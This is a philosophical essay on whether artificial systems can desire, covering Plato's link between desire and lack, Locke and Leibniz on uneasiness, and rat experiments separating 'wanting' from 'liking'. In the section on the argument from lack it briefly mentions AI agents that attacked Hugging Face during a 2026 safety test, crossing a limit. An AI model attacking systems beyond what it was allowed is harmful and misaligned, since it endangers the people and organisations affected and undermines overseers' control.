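# Whether artificial systems can desire, and whether desire requires a felt lack

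## What desire is, and what it is to lack something

Desire is the state of wanting something, such as a drink of water, news of an old friend or the end of a war. Philosophers treat it, alongside belief, as one of the basic states of mind, and ordinary explanations of what people do usually cite both a desire and a belief. For example, Nora goes to the kitchen because she wants tea and believes there is some there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), which gives this example, lists the typical effects of her desire. She tends to make herself a cup, and if she cannot do so right away she still feels the urge. The thought of tea pleases her and being without it displeases her. Her mind keeps returning to it, and tea strikes her as a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects make her state a desire and which merely tend to accompany one.

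The idea that desire involves lack goes back to Plato, though the lack in his argument need not be a feeling. An old view goes further and holds that to desire something is to feel displeasure at lacking it. Some people conclude from this view that a computer program, because it feels nothing, wants nothing and so has no motive to cross the limits that people set for it.

### How desire differs from belief

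Since Elizabeth Anscombe, philosophers have distinguished desire from belief by "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit a desire. Lauria (2017), in *The 'Guise of the Ought-to-Be'*, uses the weather to illustrate this. If Sam believes it is sunny in London when it is raining, the belief ought to change. But if Sam wants it to be sunny, the rain is no reason to give up the desire. Likewise, the fox in the fable seems to be cheating when he calls the grapes sour because he cannot reach them.

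Philosophers disagree about what "supposed to" means here. On a common reading, the person ought to act to get what he wants. Lauria objects with a case in which Romeo wants to see Juliet and could arrange it by letter, but runs into her in Venice before he has written anything. Romeo gets what he wanted without acting to get it, and nothing has gone wrong. This fits what Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, calls the standard view, on which a desire that something be so is satisfied if and only if it is so. Satisfaction in this sense does not require a feeling. A woman who wants her old school to survive gets what she wants if it survives, even if she never finds out.

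A desire is intrinsic if it is for a thing in itself and instrumental if it is for a thing as a means to something else. Parents usually want their children to do well for the children's own sake, while a commuter wants the bus to come only because it goes to the office. A desire can also be both, as when a father wants his daughter to do well for her sake and because he would lose sleep otherwise. The distinction matters because someone can have an instrumental desire without any special feeling about its object, as when a burglar wants to climb a fence.

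Desires also differ in whether they are active at the moment. Romeo wants Juliet to fare well throughout his life, even while he is asleep. Philosophers call this a standing desire. An occurrent desire, such as a craving for a cigarette, is playing some part in a person's mind right now. Some hold that only occurrent desires are real and that a standing desire is just a tendency to produce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply, which is that when Nora is delighted to notice a new tin of tea on a friend's counter, the natural explanation is that she already wanted to try new teas.

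The everyday word "wanting" has several senses. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) uses the philosopher Chris Heathwood's distinction between two of them. In the first, a person wants whatever he is disposed, for any reason, to try to get. In the second, he wants something only if it appeals to him. Somebody acting under a compulsion may want in the first sense only. Longing is narrower than either, a desire that a person feels, often painfully, for something distant or out of reach. "Want" is also an old word for lack, as in "for want of a nail", so it is easy to confuse the two meanings without noticing.

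Theories of desire differ over which of Nora's effects they make essential. Four of them will come up again:

- On action-based theories, the most widely held, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about.
- On pleasure-based theories, it is to be disposed to take pleasure in the thing's seeming to be so and displeasure in its seeming not to be.
- On good-based theories, in their most discussed form, it is for the thing to appear good to one.
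- On learning-based theories, it is to use representations of the thing to drive learning from reward.

Only the pleasure-based definition refers to a feeling. As Pettit (1998) points out in *Desire*, the action-based approach characterises desire by how it works with belief to produce action, regardless of what, if anything, it feels like.

### Plato's argument that we desire what we lack

The classic argument that desire involves lack is in Plato's *Symposium*, which W.R.M. Lamb translated for *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 3* (1925). Socrates questions the poet Agathon, who has just given a speech praising Love. They agree that love is always love of something and that the lover desires that thing. Agathon says the lover most likely does not have it while he desires it. Socrates proposes the stronger claim that whatever desires must desire something it lacks, and that there is "no desire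 if it has no lack". Agathon agrees.

In Benjamin Jowett's older translation, which the website Classical Wisdom reprints, the second half of the principle is that whoever "desires nothing is in want of nothing". This implies that every lack brings a desire with it, so a stone, which desires nothing, would lack nothing. In Lamb's version, lack is a condition of desire, so a being that lacks nothing desires nothing. The Greek supports Lamb. Under Plato's principle, then, we can infer that a being that desires something also lacks something, but not that a being that lacks something also desires something.

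If we desire only what we lack, a strong man cannot wish to be strong, nor a tall man to be tall. Socrates himself raises the objection that healthy people do say they want to be healthy, and rich people that they want to be rich. He answers that these people already have their health or riches, whether they wish to or not, so they cannot desire to have them now. They mean that they want to keep them in the future. Since they do not yet have tomorrow's health or riches, they still desire something they lack. Socrates concludes that everyone who desires something desires what is "not provided or present".

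The weakest part of this reasoning is the inference that nobody has a wish if the wish can make no difference, since people do wish that they had never been born. But the reply about the future does not depend on this inference, because it gives a better description of what the strong man wants. It does, however, leave only a very thin sense of lack. The strong man may be in perfect condition and feel splendid. He lacks only tomorrow's strength, in the same way that everyone lacks whatever is still in the future.

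Most modern philosophers accept some version of the principle that we desire only what we lack. Lauria and Deonna write in *The Nature of Desire* (2017) that "Desires are for absences". A wish to climb Mount Etna, for example, ends once one has climbed it. Lauria calls this the "death of desire" principle and finds it in Plato, Aquinas, Descartes, Hobbes, Locke and Sartre. Suppose Sam wants to see Niagara Falls, and Mary takes him there. While enjoying the view, he announces that he wants to see Niagara Falls. Mary is rightly baffled. Sam may want to go on seeing the Falls, but that is a different desire, as Socrates told the strong man.

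Lauria's version differs from Plato's in that desire depends on what people take to be true rather than on what they have. For Lauria, a desire ends when the person comes to believe (or see, or otherwise represent) that its object is the case. For example, a man whose lottery ticket has won still wants to win if he hasn't checked the numbers. A man who has misread the numbers and wrongly believes he has won no longer wants to.

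The philosopher Graham Oddie has offered an apparent counterexample. Suppose that Hillary runs for the American presidency, wanting to be the first woman to hold it, and wins. Oddie thinks she can still want to be the first female president while knowing that she is. According to the blog Atheist Ethicist (2018), his reason is that if the desire had ended on election night, she could not now be experiencing its satisfaction. This case is harder than that of the strong man, because Socrates' answer does not apply to it. The strong man can lose his strength, so he can still want to keep it, but no later event can change the fact that Hillary was the first woman to hold the office.

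A defender of the principle can reply that Hillary's attitude after the election is gladness, not desire. Lauria observes that being happy about something, unlike desiring it, usually requires believing that it is so. This seems the better description, but it does not settle the matter. A philosopher who thinks that to desire a thing is for it to appear good has no obvious reason to say that the desire stops when the thing arrives. Lauria argues that neither action-based nor good-based theories can explain the principle, and prefers the view that to desire something is to represent it as what ought to be. Pineda-Oliva, in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, argues that Lauria's view and the good-based one face the same problem. Nobody in this dispute needs to claim that desire feels like anything. Oddie's position implies that desire does not require even an absence. If that position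 is wrong and desire does require one, it remains an open question whether anyone has to feel it.

### Four things that "lack" can mean

Thirst shows that "lack" can refer to many different things. For example, a woman on a long walk in hot weather wants a drink of water.

She wants to drink and is not drinking. This is an absence, meaning only that what she wants is not the case, or not yet securely so. The same would be true if she had drunk a litre five minutes earlier and merely liked the idea of another glass at dinner.

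Her body may also be short of water. That is a need, a shortfall from what a system requires to keep going or to work well. If she is absorbed in the map, she can need water without knowing it, as can a neglected pot plant, which has no knowledge at all.

A felt lack is a conscious experience of missing something, such as having a dry mouth and being unpleasantly aware that there is nothing to drink. It usually goes with a need but can occur without one, as when nerves dry out the mouth of a speaker who has had plenty of water.

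The last sense is constitutive lack. For the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre and the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, a human being is a subject because of a gap that no object can fill, and the woman still has it after drinking all the water she can. Kingston University's *Desire* quotes Lacan's formula, "Desire is a relation of being to lack". A later section on chatbots and psychoanalysis explains how this lack is supposed to work.

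Plato's argument supports only a link between desire and absence. The strong man who wants to stay strong has no need of strength, since he has it, and he may feel no discomfort. The argument also doesn't imply that his lack can never be filled, since he may well get what he wants. Socrates and Agathon never discuss how desire feels. The *Symposium* gives a more painful picture a little later, when Socrates repeats a story in which Love is the child of Poverty and Resource, barefoot and homeless, and "ever dwells with want". Readers who remember Plato as the philosopher of painful longing are probably thinking of that passage, but it is a myth about Love's parentage and adds no premise to the argument with Agathon.

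The stronger claim, that desire is a felt lack, needs support from elsewhere, and some philosophers offer it. Daniel Friedrich, as summarised by Lauria and Deonna, holds that desire involves a distinctive feeling of "felt need", so to desire a cup of coffee is to feel that one needs it and must have it. Galen Strawson argues that nothing can be a desire for anything without consciousness, and links desire to pleasure and displeasure. Both positions are serious but contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a learning-based theory allows desires in a creature that by its nature can neither move nor feel, but grants that this is hard to accept. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that an AI system without feelings could in principle have the moral capacities of a person. It answers the objection that such a system could desire nothing by calling the tie between desire and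 experience "one controversial view among others".

### The argument from lack

Several writers have applied these ideas to machines. In *Whence Machine Volition?*, the computer scientist Robin K. Hill denies that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, wants to win. Hill grants that one can write a goal into a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in many ways. But nothing in the model shows where a goal would come from, and Hill ends by asking what about wanting eludes computation. In *Knowledge Without a Knower*, Hoard writes from a psychoanalytic standpoint that human speakers carry lack and desire because they were initiated into language, while a language model has no desire and "no experience of not knowing". *sentience or silos*, an essay for general readers, asks whether AI could ever become sentient "without a body to give it desires".

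The argument below is a reconstruction that joins claims such writers make separately, so none of them should be held responsible for all of it.

1. To desire something is to feel a lack.
2. A felt lack needs consciousness, and it needs a source from which the longing arises, such as a living body, a personal history or entry into language.
3. Artificial systems have neither consciousness nor such a source.
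4. So artificial systems desire nothing.
5. Only a being with desires has a motive to cross a limit.
6. Besides, a system with ready access to its knowledge lacks nothing that crossing a limit could supply.
7. So artificial systems have no motive to cross a limit.

Crossing a limit here means going past something that one represents as a limit, whether for the thrill or because something useful lies beyond it. The conclusion concerns only motives. Hill points out that people who worry about AI "going rogue" may mean that it turns against humanity, or that it causes harm its programmers failed to foresee. An argument that machines have no motives would address only the first worry.

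The first four steps are valid. Premise 2 requires both consciousness and a source, so a machine that lacked either one would fail. Someone who thinks that machines might be conscious can therefore still defend the argument by insisting on the source. But it is hard to say what the source must be. In the comments on *sentience or silos*, one reader says that AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, "wants" to win in the sense that it pursues that goal. The essay's author answers that people prompt such programs to play, whereas humans generate their own original desires. The reader replies that "constructed" would be a better word than "prompted", and that evolution constructed humans too. It is not obvious why getting goals from outside would disqualify a machine but not a person.

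Premise 6 provides a separate route to the conclusion for anyone who rejects step 4. Even if an artificial system has desires, the argument goes, it would have no reason to cross a limit if it already had everything it could learn or gain by doing so. This assumes that one crosses a limit only to obtain something one lacks, and that ready access to what one knows leaves nothing worth obtaining. Both assumptions are doubtful. A counterexample to the second is a librarian who has a perfect catalogue but still wants a book that the library does not own.

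The main weakness is the ambiguity of the word "lack". If it means absence, premise 1 without the word "feel" is roughly what Plato argued for, but premise 2 is false, because an absence requires neither consciousness nor a living body. A win that a program has not yet achieved is absent in the same sense as the strong man's future strength. If "lack" means a felt lack, premise 2 is plausible, at least about consciousness, but Plato's argument no longer supports premise 1, which then depends on a contested theory of desire. Premise 6 uses "lack" in a third sense, to mean missing information or resources, which are absences and may also be needs. The argument therefore cannot rest on the *Symposium*, though it may still be sound if there is independent reason to believe that every desire is a felt lack.

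We can find out by looking at cases. *Desire in AI*, a handbook chapter that the philosophers' directory PhilPeople lists as forthcoming, proposes that AI systems can help evaluate possible sets of conditions for desire, so we can use AI systems to test theories of desire as well as using the theories to assess AI systems. Hunger comes first because it fits premise 1 best. Rats and people who seem to want things without feeling any lack are harder to reconcile with that premise. AlphaGo is relevant to premise 1 and step 4 because, on one theory, desire consists in something close to learning from reward. Robots with needs of their own test premise 2's requirement of a bodily source and premise 3's claim that a machine couldn't have one.

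Chatbots, and the language agents that add memory, planning and the power to act to a language model, state preferences and pursue them, which makes step 4 harder to defend. Psychoanalytic theory returns to premises 2 and 3 with a different source, entry into language. Plato's gods, and programs that seek out new information, test premise 6. Augustine, who as a boy stole pears he did not want to eat, tests premise 5, as do the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test in 2026. The attack also bears on the conclusion, because those agents crossed a limit and that needs an explanation.

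## Hunger and the claim that every desire is an uneasiness

Hunger is the best case for premise 1 of the argument from lack, that to desire something is to feel a lack. A woman who has missed lunch is short of food, feels bad and wants to eat, and a meal usually ends all three. The English philosopher John Locke thought desire in general works like this.

### Locke's drunkard

In the first edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke held that people will whatever they take to be the greater good. His friend William Molyneux objected that this makes every sin a mistake of the understanding, so that a man could be damned for not knowing better. Locke then changed his mind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* recounts. Glauser finds it hard to tell how much Molyneux's objection influenced Locke, but has no doubt that Locke took seriously the problem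 in Ovid's line about seeing the better course and following the worse.

Locke's example in *An Essay, Book II, Chapter XXI* is a drunkard who knows that his health is failing and his money is running out. He admits that these matter more than an evening's drinking, and when sober he resolves to stop. But at the usual hour he misses his companions, feels "the habitual thirst after his cups" and goes to the tavern. Locke concludes that the most pressing uneasiness a person feels at the time usually moves the will. Future health cannot act on the man now because it is absent, and the thought of it can move him only once it makes him uneasy at being without it. Locke also thinks God gave people recurring hunger and thirst because uneasiness gets them to look after themselves.

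Locke's example of the drunkard shows that a person can judge something best and still not pursue it. But Locke can conclude that uneasiness moves the man only by assuming that nothing else in the man's mind could. That assumption seems wrong, because the man also has a habit, a liking for company and a cheerful expectation of the first glass, and he may walk to the tavern in a good mood.

Locke is also unclear about how uneasiness and desire are related. *Uneasiness and Desire in Locke* (2014) points out that he calls desire an uneasiness in one passage but implies in another that desire causes uneasiness, in which case the two are presumably distinct. Locke says that uneasiness motivates us to change, while present satisfaction motivates us to carry on as we are. So Plato's strong man, who wants to stay strong, can have a motive without any uneasiness. Locke can avoid a contradiction by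 denying that this motive is a desire, but then the ordinary wish to stay healthy is not a desire until one starts to worry.

### Leibniz on uneasiness too small to notice

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz answered Locke in a dialogue, *New Essays on Human Understanding*. Locke's spokesman in the dialogue defines desire as the uneasiness a man has because something that would delight him is absent. Leibniz admires the observation but denies that this uneasiness is always a real displeasure. He thinks most of what drives us is perceptions too small to notice, which settle whether we turn left or right when we would say it made no difference to us. For example, someone with a good appetite already has a slight irritation of the stomach. In hunger, the same irritation is strong enough to be unpleasant.

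Leibniz's account describes everyday wanting better than Locke's. People shift in their chairs before they notice any discomfort, and they reach for a biscuit without having suffered from not having one. But the account creates a problem for premise 1. If "felt" keeps its ordinary meaning, Leibniz has described many desires that are not felt lacks. If we stretch the word to cover promptings nobody notices, premise 1 may still be true, but we lose the reason for accepting premise 2, that a felt lack requires consciousness.

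A defender of the argument can reply that these promptings still belong to a mind and would hurt if they grew, whereas a falling fuel gauge will never hurt, however low it goes. This difference is real, but it supports a different claim, that only a being capable of feeling can have desires. That claim still allows a particular desire not to be a feeling.

### Drive reduction and the rats that worked for saccharin

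In the twentieth century psychologists turned a similar idea into a theory they could test on animals. They called the push behind behaviour a drive, which Le Moyne College's *Motivation* (2025) defines as an internal state of tension that motivates an organism to act to reduce the tension. Clark Hull, an American psychologist, gave the best-known version in 1943. On Hull's theory, going without food produces a drive, and whatever reduces the drive strengthens the behaviour that came just before it. He also proposed that

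E = H × D,

where E is the tendency to make a response, H is the strength of the habit and D is the strength of the drive. If D is zero then so is E, however strong the habit. A rat with no drive does nothing, much as Locke's contented man has no motive to change anything. But Hull's drive is a bodily state that need not be felt, so his theory links behaviour to need and only indirectly to felt lack.

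In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby tested the theory with saccharin, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy, so it leaves a hungry rat as short of food as before. If only the reduction of a need can reward behaviour, hungry rats should not learn to do anything for saccharin. But they learned which way to turn in a T-shaped maze to reach it, and they went on working for it. Their persistence counts against a possible reply from Hull's supporters, that sweetness had become rewarding by association with nourishing food, beginning with the mother's milk. If so, its appeal should have faded as the rats kept drinking something sweet that did not feed them.

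Other experimenters did the reverse and fed animals without letting them taste the food. Anselme (2016) reports that food delivered into a vein or straight into the stomach does little to reduce appetite, unless the amount put in the stomach is at least 40% of what the animal normally eats. Meeting a need can still reward behaviour, though other things can too. Neal Miller and Marion Kessen found in 1952 that rats would learn a maze for milk piped into the stomach, though milk they drank was a stronger reward.

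Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, thinks that brain stimulation did more than anything else to turn psychologists against drive theories. In the 1960s researchers placed electrodes in rats' brains, mostly in the lateral hypothalamus, and found that the rats would work to switch the current on. When the researchers gave the same stimulation for free, rats suddenly started eating or drinking. If hunger is a tension that animals try to get rid of, a current that turns it on ought to be something they avoid. (Berridge's own theory, on which goals exert a pull he calls incentive salience, comes up in the next section.)

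Well-fed rats drink saccharin too, though they have no hunger to soothe. This counts against one way Locke could accept the saccharin result, which is to say that the sweet taste soothed the rats' unpleasant feeling of hunger without feeding them. The experiment would then separate reward from need without testing whether desire requires a felt lack. *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* offers a better explanation. It treats the pleasure of a taste as an early estimate of what the food will later do for the body, which is usually right for ripe fruit and always wrong for saccharin. This would explain why rats like sweet things without supposing that drinking relieves anything.

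### Butlin's argument that hunger is not a desire

Locke counts hunger among the natural desires, but the philosopher Patrick Butlin denies that it is a desire. In *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017), he distinguishes desires from basic drives, such as the drive for food, on the ground that experiments on "incentive learning" show that the two influence action differently.

*The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes several of these experiments. In one, researchers gave hungry rats a lever and a chain, one of which earned food pellets and the other a sugar solution. When the researchers then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry, the rats worked harder for the solution only if they had already had a chance to drink it while thirsty. Changes in hunger gave similar results. Rats that had learned to press a lever while hungry did not immediately press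 less once they were well fed, and rats that had learned while well fed did not immediately press more once they were hungry.

Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues confirmed part of this in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. Making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their lever pressing unless they had previously eaten the pellets in that less hungry state. The lever delivered no food during these tests, so the rats could not learn the food's new value while pressing.

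With the experiments filled in, the argument that hunger is not a desire goes roughly as follows.

1. A desire for food works together with knowledge of how to get food. An animal that has both will act to get it.
2. So if hunger were a desire for food, an animal that knew the lever brought food would press more as soon as it became hungrier, and less as soon as it became less hungry.
3. In the experiments, pressing did not change until the animals had eaten the food in their new state.
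4. So hunger is not a desire for food. It is a drive that changes how rewarding food is when the animal eats it, and the animal learns from this how much to want the food.

Brain research fits the last step. Rolls, in *Motivation Explained*, holds that hunger changes the reward value of food but not how the brain represents its taste. In humans, *Hunger improves reinforcement-driven but not planned action* (van Swieten, Bogacz and Manohar, 2021) found that hunger affected reinforcement-driven actions but did not affect planning. This is weaker support, since a laboratory task is quite different from an everyday decision about what to eat.

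Step 2 of the argument is the most open to challenge. Hunger immediately makes rats go to the food tray more often, even while their lever pressing stays the same. So hunger acts directly on some food-seeking behaviour, and someone who thinks going to the tray already shows a desire for food will not be persuaded. Butlin has the better case if desires are states that guide an animal's choice of means, since pressing a lever is a means of getting food in a way that walking up to it hardly is.

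### Matthen's argument that hunger is nothing but a desire

Mohan Matthen takes the opposite view in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, arguing that hunger is "a pure underived desire to eat". He calls it underived because nobody reasons their way to it from another desire, such as a desire to stay healthy, and pure because no sensation or other mental state is part of it. The body produces hunger by sending hormones, chiefly ghrelin, to the brain. This desire is enough to give a person a reason to eat, though other reasons can outweigh it.

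Matthen imagines being hungry at one in the afternoon, having had only a coffee since seven. Normally he notices and eats. If he has a doctoral examination to attend, he wants to eat but puts it off. If a difficult paper absorbs him, he is hungry but unaware of it, and does nothing about it.

Matthen rejects the view that hunger is an unpleasant condition that we eat to relieve. Hunger can be pleasant, as when we look forward to a holiday feast. He also imagines an animal that is always hungry and eats all the time, much as it breathes. Hunger makes it eat, even though eating never makes it less hungry. Hunger is also not a feeling in the stomach. People are often hungry at mealtimes without any pangs, and when they do have a stomach pain, they recognise it as a hunger pang because they want to eat.

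Hunger also does not track need closely. People get hungry at certain times of day, when they smell good food, or when they believe, even falsely, that they ate less than usual at their last meal. This is useful because food takes hours to digest, and an animal that ate until its energy stores were full would eat far too much. Over time, people match what they eat to what they need quite accurately. According to the Kavli Foundation's *How Do You Know You're Thirsty?*, a typical person eats about a million calories a year and barely changes weight, without consciously keeping count.

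For Matthen, hunger is a feeling of wanting to eat that need not include any sense of something missing. Modern allies of Locke such as Ombrato and Phillips would object. In *The mind of the hungry agent* (2020), they accept that people are sometimes pleased to be hungry, but think the way hunger feels must help to explain how it motivates us. On their account, hunger combines an unpleasant reaction to a state of need with bodily feelings and a shift of attention. This seems right about severe hunger, which can be a form of misery, but less convincing about the mild hunger people feel at noon just because it is their usual time to eat.

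The rats that learned to press the lever when well fed knew that it brought food, but they pressed no more when they became hungry. This is a problem for Matthen, because if hunger is a desire to eat, they should have pressed more. Matthen says that he and Butlin disagree about what makes one desire derive from another, but that does not explain why hunger failed to increase the pressing. A better reply is that hunger moves an animal to eat what is in front of it, as Matthen's dog eats from its bowl, whereas working for a particular food depends on having learned that the food is good to eat when hungry. The two philosophers would then disagree mainly about whether to call hunger a desire. Neither view supports premise 1, because on Butlin's an animal can be hungry without yet wanting food, and on Matthen's it can want food without feeling that it lacks anything.

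### Fasting, illness and dessert

Most people who are hungry during a religious fast do want to eat but have a stronger reason not to, like Matthen before the examination. Their fasting therefore doesn't show that the felt lack can occur without the desire. Locke's account also allows for fasting, since he says that people can suspend a desire while they consider whether to act on it.

Illness does so more clearly. A man with a stomach bug who has eaten nothing for two days may need food and feel hollow and weak without it, yet not want any because the thought of soup disgusts him. Matthen would say that he is not really hungry. That may be so, but he has the unpleasant bodily feeling that was supposed to be the desire. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* gives a milder example of children who skip a meal and become grumpy rather than hungry until they take the first bite. Their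 uneasiness comes from a lack of food, but it is not yet a desire for food, because the bad mood does not incline them to eat.

Wanting dessert after a large meal is the opposite case. The diner is uncomfortably full and has no need of food, but she wants some lemon tart when the waiter brings it out. Locke would have to say that the sight of the tart makes her uneasy at not having it. Sometimes it does, especially if she has to wait. But suppose the waiter puts a slice in front of her before she has had time to miss it, and she picks up her fork with pleasure. The only reason to think she felt a pang too brief to notice is the theory that every desire is an uneasiness, and a pang she never noticed is not a felt lack anyway.

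### Whether the uneasiness is the desire, its cause or a sign of it

A more general objection also applies to the claim that the uneasiness is the desire. Carruthers (2025) reports in *Pleasure and Desire* that most philosophers analyse displeasure in terms of desire, so that an unpleasant experience is one that a person wants not to have. If they are right, the discomfort of hunger is unpleasant because the hungry person wants it to stop. This desire for it to stop cannot consist in a further discomfort, because that discomfort would require another desire for it to stop, and so on without end. Carruthers rejects the majority view and treats displeasure as more basic than desire, and a defender of premise 1 needs to do the same.

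The uneasiness of hunger cannot be the same thing as the desire to eat, since the ill man has only the uneasiness and the diner has only the desire. But the uneasiness is often a sign of the desire. The woman who missed lunch notices her irritability and stomach pain and realises that she wants to eat. The uneasiness can also be a cause, since she may go to the kitchen because of a nagging discomfort when she would otherwise have gone on working. And if Butlin is right, being hungry while eating is part of how animals come to want particular foods.

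That leaves the weaker claim suggested by the reply to Leibniz, that only a being capable of feeling can have desires, whether or not it feels anything on a given occasion. If true, this would rule out desire in machines that cannot feel. The hunger cases cannot refute it, because the people in them can all feel and the rats very probably can too.

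## Rats and people who want without feeling a lack

If desire is a kind of feeling, an animal's feelings should change when it starts to want something more or stops wanting it. Neuroscientists have tested something close to this by changing how hard rats try to get food and checking whether their enjoyment of it also changes.

### How researchers tell "liking" from "wanting"

In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) argue that "wanting" and "liking" are separate processes in the brain. They say experimenters used to conflate the two by assuming that a rat that presses a bar for sugar must like sugar. "Wanting" attracts an animal to a reward and motivates it to work for the reward and consume it. "Liking" is the brain's evaluation of how good the reward is once the animal has it. Berridge and Robinson keep the quotation marks because these processes usually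 produce conscious desire and pleasure but, in their view, can also occur without them.

Researchers measure a rat's "wanting" by what it approaches, chooses, eats or works for, and its "liking" by its facial reactions to tastes. Newborn babies react differently to sweet and bitter tastes on their first day of life. Rats do something similar, sticking out their tongues and licking their paws for sugar, and gaping and shaking their heads at bitter quinine. The experimenter runs the liquid into the rat's mouth through a tube, films the face from below and counts the movements in slow motion. The rat doesn't have to seek the liquid or choose to drink it, so "wanting" should not affect the result. Researchers still use the test, for example in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026).

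Berridge's technical name for "wanting" is incentive salience. A cue that predicts a reward, such as the smell of a bakery, becomes attractive in itself. Its attractiveness depends on the body's current state. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* credits this idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested that a food cue motivates a hungry animal far more than a full one.

Neither measure directly shows what a rat feels. Tongue movements are good evidence of pleasure, but the taste test doesn't detect a feeling of missing something. So the rat experiments provide direct evidence about whether wanting is a form of pleasure, but only indirect evidence about whether it is a felt lack, as premise 1 claims.

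### Rats that liked sugar but would not eat

Dopamine is a chemical that brain cells use to signal, and journalists often call it the brain's pleasure chemical. (It also has a role in learning, which the section on AlphaGo discusses.) If dopamine produced pleasure, rats without it should not enjoy sugar. Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine cells. Rats with this damage can still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food and will starve unless fed through a tube. Twelve of the 28 ate nothing by themselves throughout the main experiment, which ended 17 days after surgery. Eight of the twelve had lost over 98% of the dopamine in the neostriatum, one of the main regions that receive it. Three of those eight had lost over 99% both there and in the nucleus accumbens, another such region.

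When sugar water reached their mouths, the twelve rats made as many "liking" movements as healthy rats did, and they made more when the solution was stronger. They also reacted normally to quinine.

Berridge and Robinson tested whether these movements were only reflexes, since a rat makes them even after surgeons have disconnected its forebrain. They gave eight of the damaged rats a new sweet taste, followed each time by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After three pairings these rats reacted to the taste mostly with disgust, as healthy rats did. Rats with a disconnected forebrain cannot learn this, so the damaged rats' facial reactions still reflected an evaluation by the forebrain.

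Berridge and Elliot Valenstein had earlier produced the opposite combination with the kind of brain stimulation that 1960s experiments had used to make rats eat. Their rats also ate eagerly, but showed no more pleasure in the taste than before and, if anything, slightly more disgust.

Studies using other measures of pleasure have had different results. In *Behavioral characterization of the 6-hydroxidopamine model of Parkinson's disease* (2013), rats with dopamine damage showed a weaker preference for sugar, which the study describes as a loss of pleasure. *What can rodent models tell us about apathy and associated neuropsychiatric symptoms* (2016) reviewed experiments in which such rats chose between water and sugar water, and found no clear pattern. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* (2024) points out that rats given drugs that block dopamine lick in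 shorter bursts, as they do when the sugar is weaker.

*Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* (2015) had already replied to such objections that a rat must go to a bottle and choose to drink from it, so these tests measure "wanting" as well as "liking". This seems right about the choice tests, but the licking result is harder to dismiss because the drug had the same effect as watering down the sugar.

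Researchers also disagree about whether dopamine controls wanting at all. According to *Putting desire on a budget* (2012), changing an animal's dopamine changes how much work it will do for the food it prefers, but not which food it prefers when neither takes work to get. So the damaged rats may still have wanted food but not made the effort to get it. This is less plausible for food right in front of them, although chewing may be an effort for a rat with almost no dopamine.

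Nobody knows whether the starving rats felt hungry. If they did, they were like the man with a stomach bug, who feels hollow but does not want soup, except that food still tasted good to them. Feeling a lack and being able to enjoy food normally go with seeking it, but these rats would have had both and still not sought food.

### The lever that predicted salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) changed what rats wanted by making them short of sodium, a less crude method than damaging their brains. (This is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson, Berridge's co-author in 1998.) Twelve rats first learned that whenever one metal lever came out of the wall, a liquid about three times as salty as seawater, which they found disgusting, would flow through a tube into their mouths. Another lever predicted sugar water and a third predicted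 nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever when it appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

One night the experimenters gave the rats injections that produced a strong appetite for salt, which the rats had never had before. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although the salt liquid had always tasted disgusting to them. They treated the other two levers as they had before. When their sodium returned to normal, they lost most of their interest in the salt lever.

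Robinson and Berridge use a formula to describe the change. If we leave out rewards expected later, the pull of a cue is

r + log κ,

where r is the value the rat has learned from experience and κ (kappa) represents the current state of the brain's motivational systems. Normally κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the salt lever is as repellent as experience has made it. A shortage of sodium raises κ. Once log κ is large enough to outweigh the negative r, the lever attracts the rat, which needs no new experience of salt.

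This seems to conflict with the hunger experiments, in which hungry rats did not press a lever more until they had eaten the food while hungry. Robinson and Berridge explain that a rat chooses an action based on how good its outcome was in the past, but its brain recalculates how attractive a cue is each time. That would also explain why rats go to the food tray as soon as they are hungry.

The rats' attraction to the lever cannot have come from remembered pleasure, because they had none to remember. But they were short of sodium and may have felt a craving for salt, so this is not a case of wanting without need. Over 80% of them also made "liking" faces towards the end of the lever's appearance, before they had tasted anything, so it is not clearly a case of wanting without pleasure either. Someone who agrees with Locke that uneasiness moves us could say that the lever attracted the rats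 because it signalled relief. It is less clear why a rat seeking relief would nibble metal with no salt on it.

### Faces too brief to see

People can report their feelings, which makes them better subjects for testing premise 1. In *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) asked 39 students how thirsty they were, then had them classify faces on a screen as male or female. Just before each face, another appeared for 16 milliseconds. These hidden faces were all happy, all neutral or all angry over the eight trials. In a later test, the students could not pick out the hidden faces better than chance. After the trials, the students poured themselves a fruit drink from a jug and drank as much as they liked. They rated how pleasant and how aroused they felt just before or just after drinking.

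For students one standard deviation above average in thirst, the regression estimates were about 79 ml poured and 46 ml drunk after seeing happy faces, compared with 37 ml poured and 12 ml drunk after seeing angry faces. Their reported mood did not differ significantly, and it was slightly better after the angry faces. The faces had no reliable effect on students who were not thirsty.

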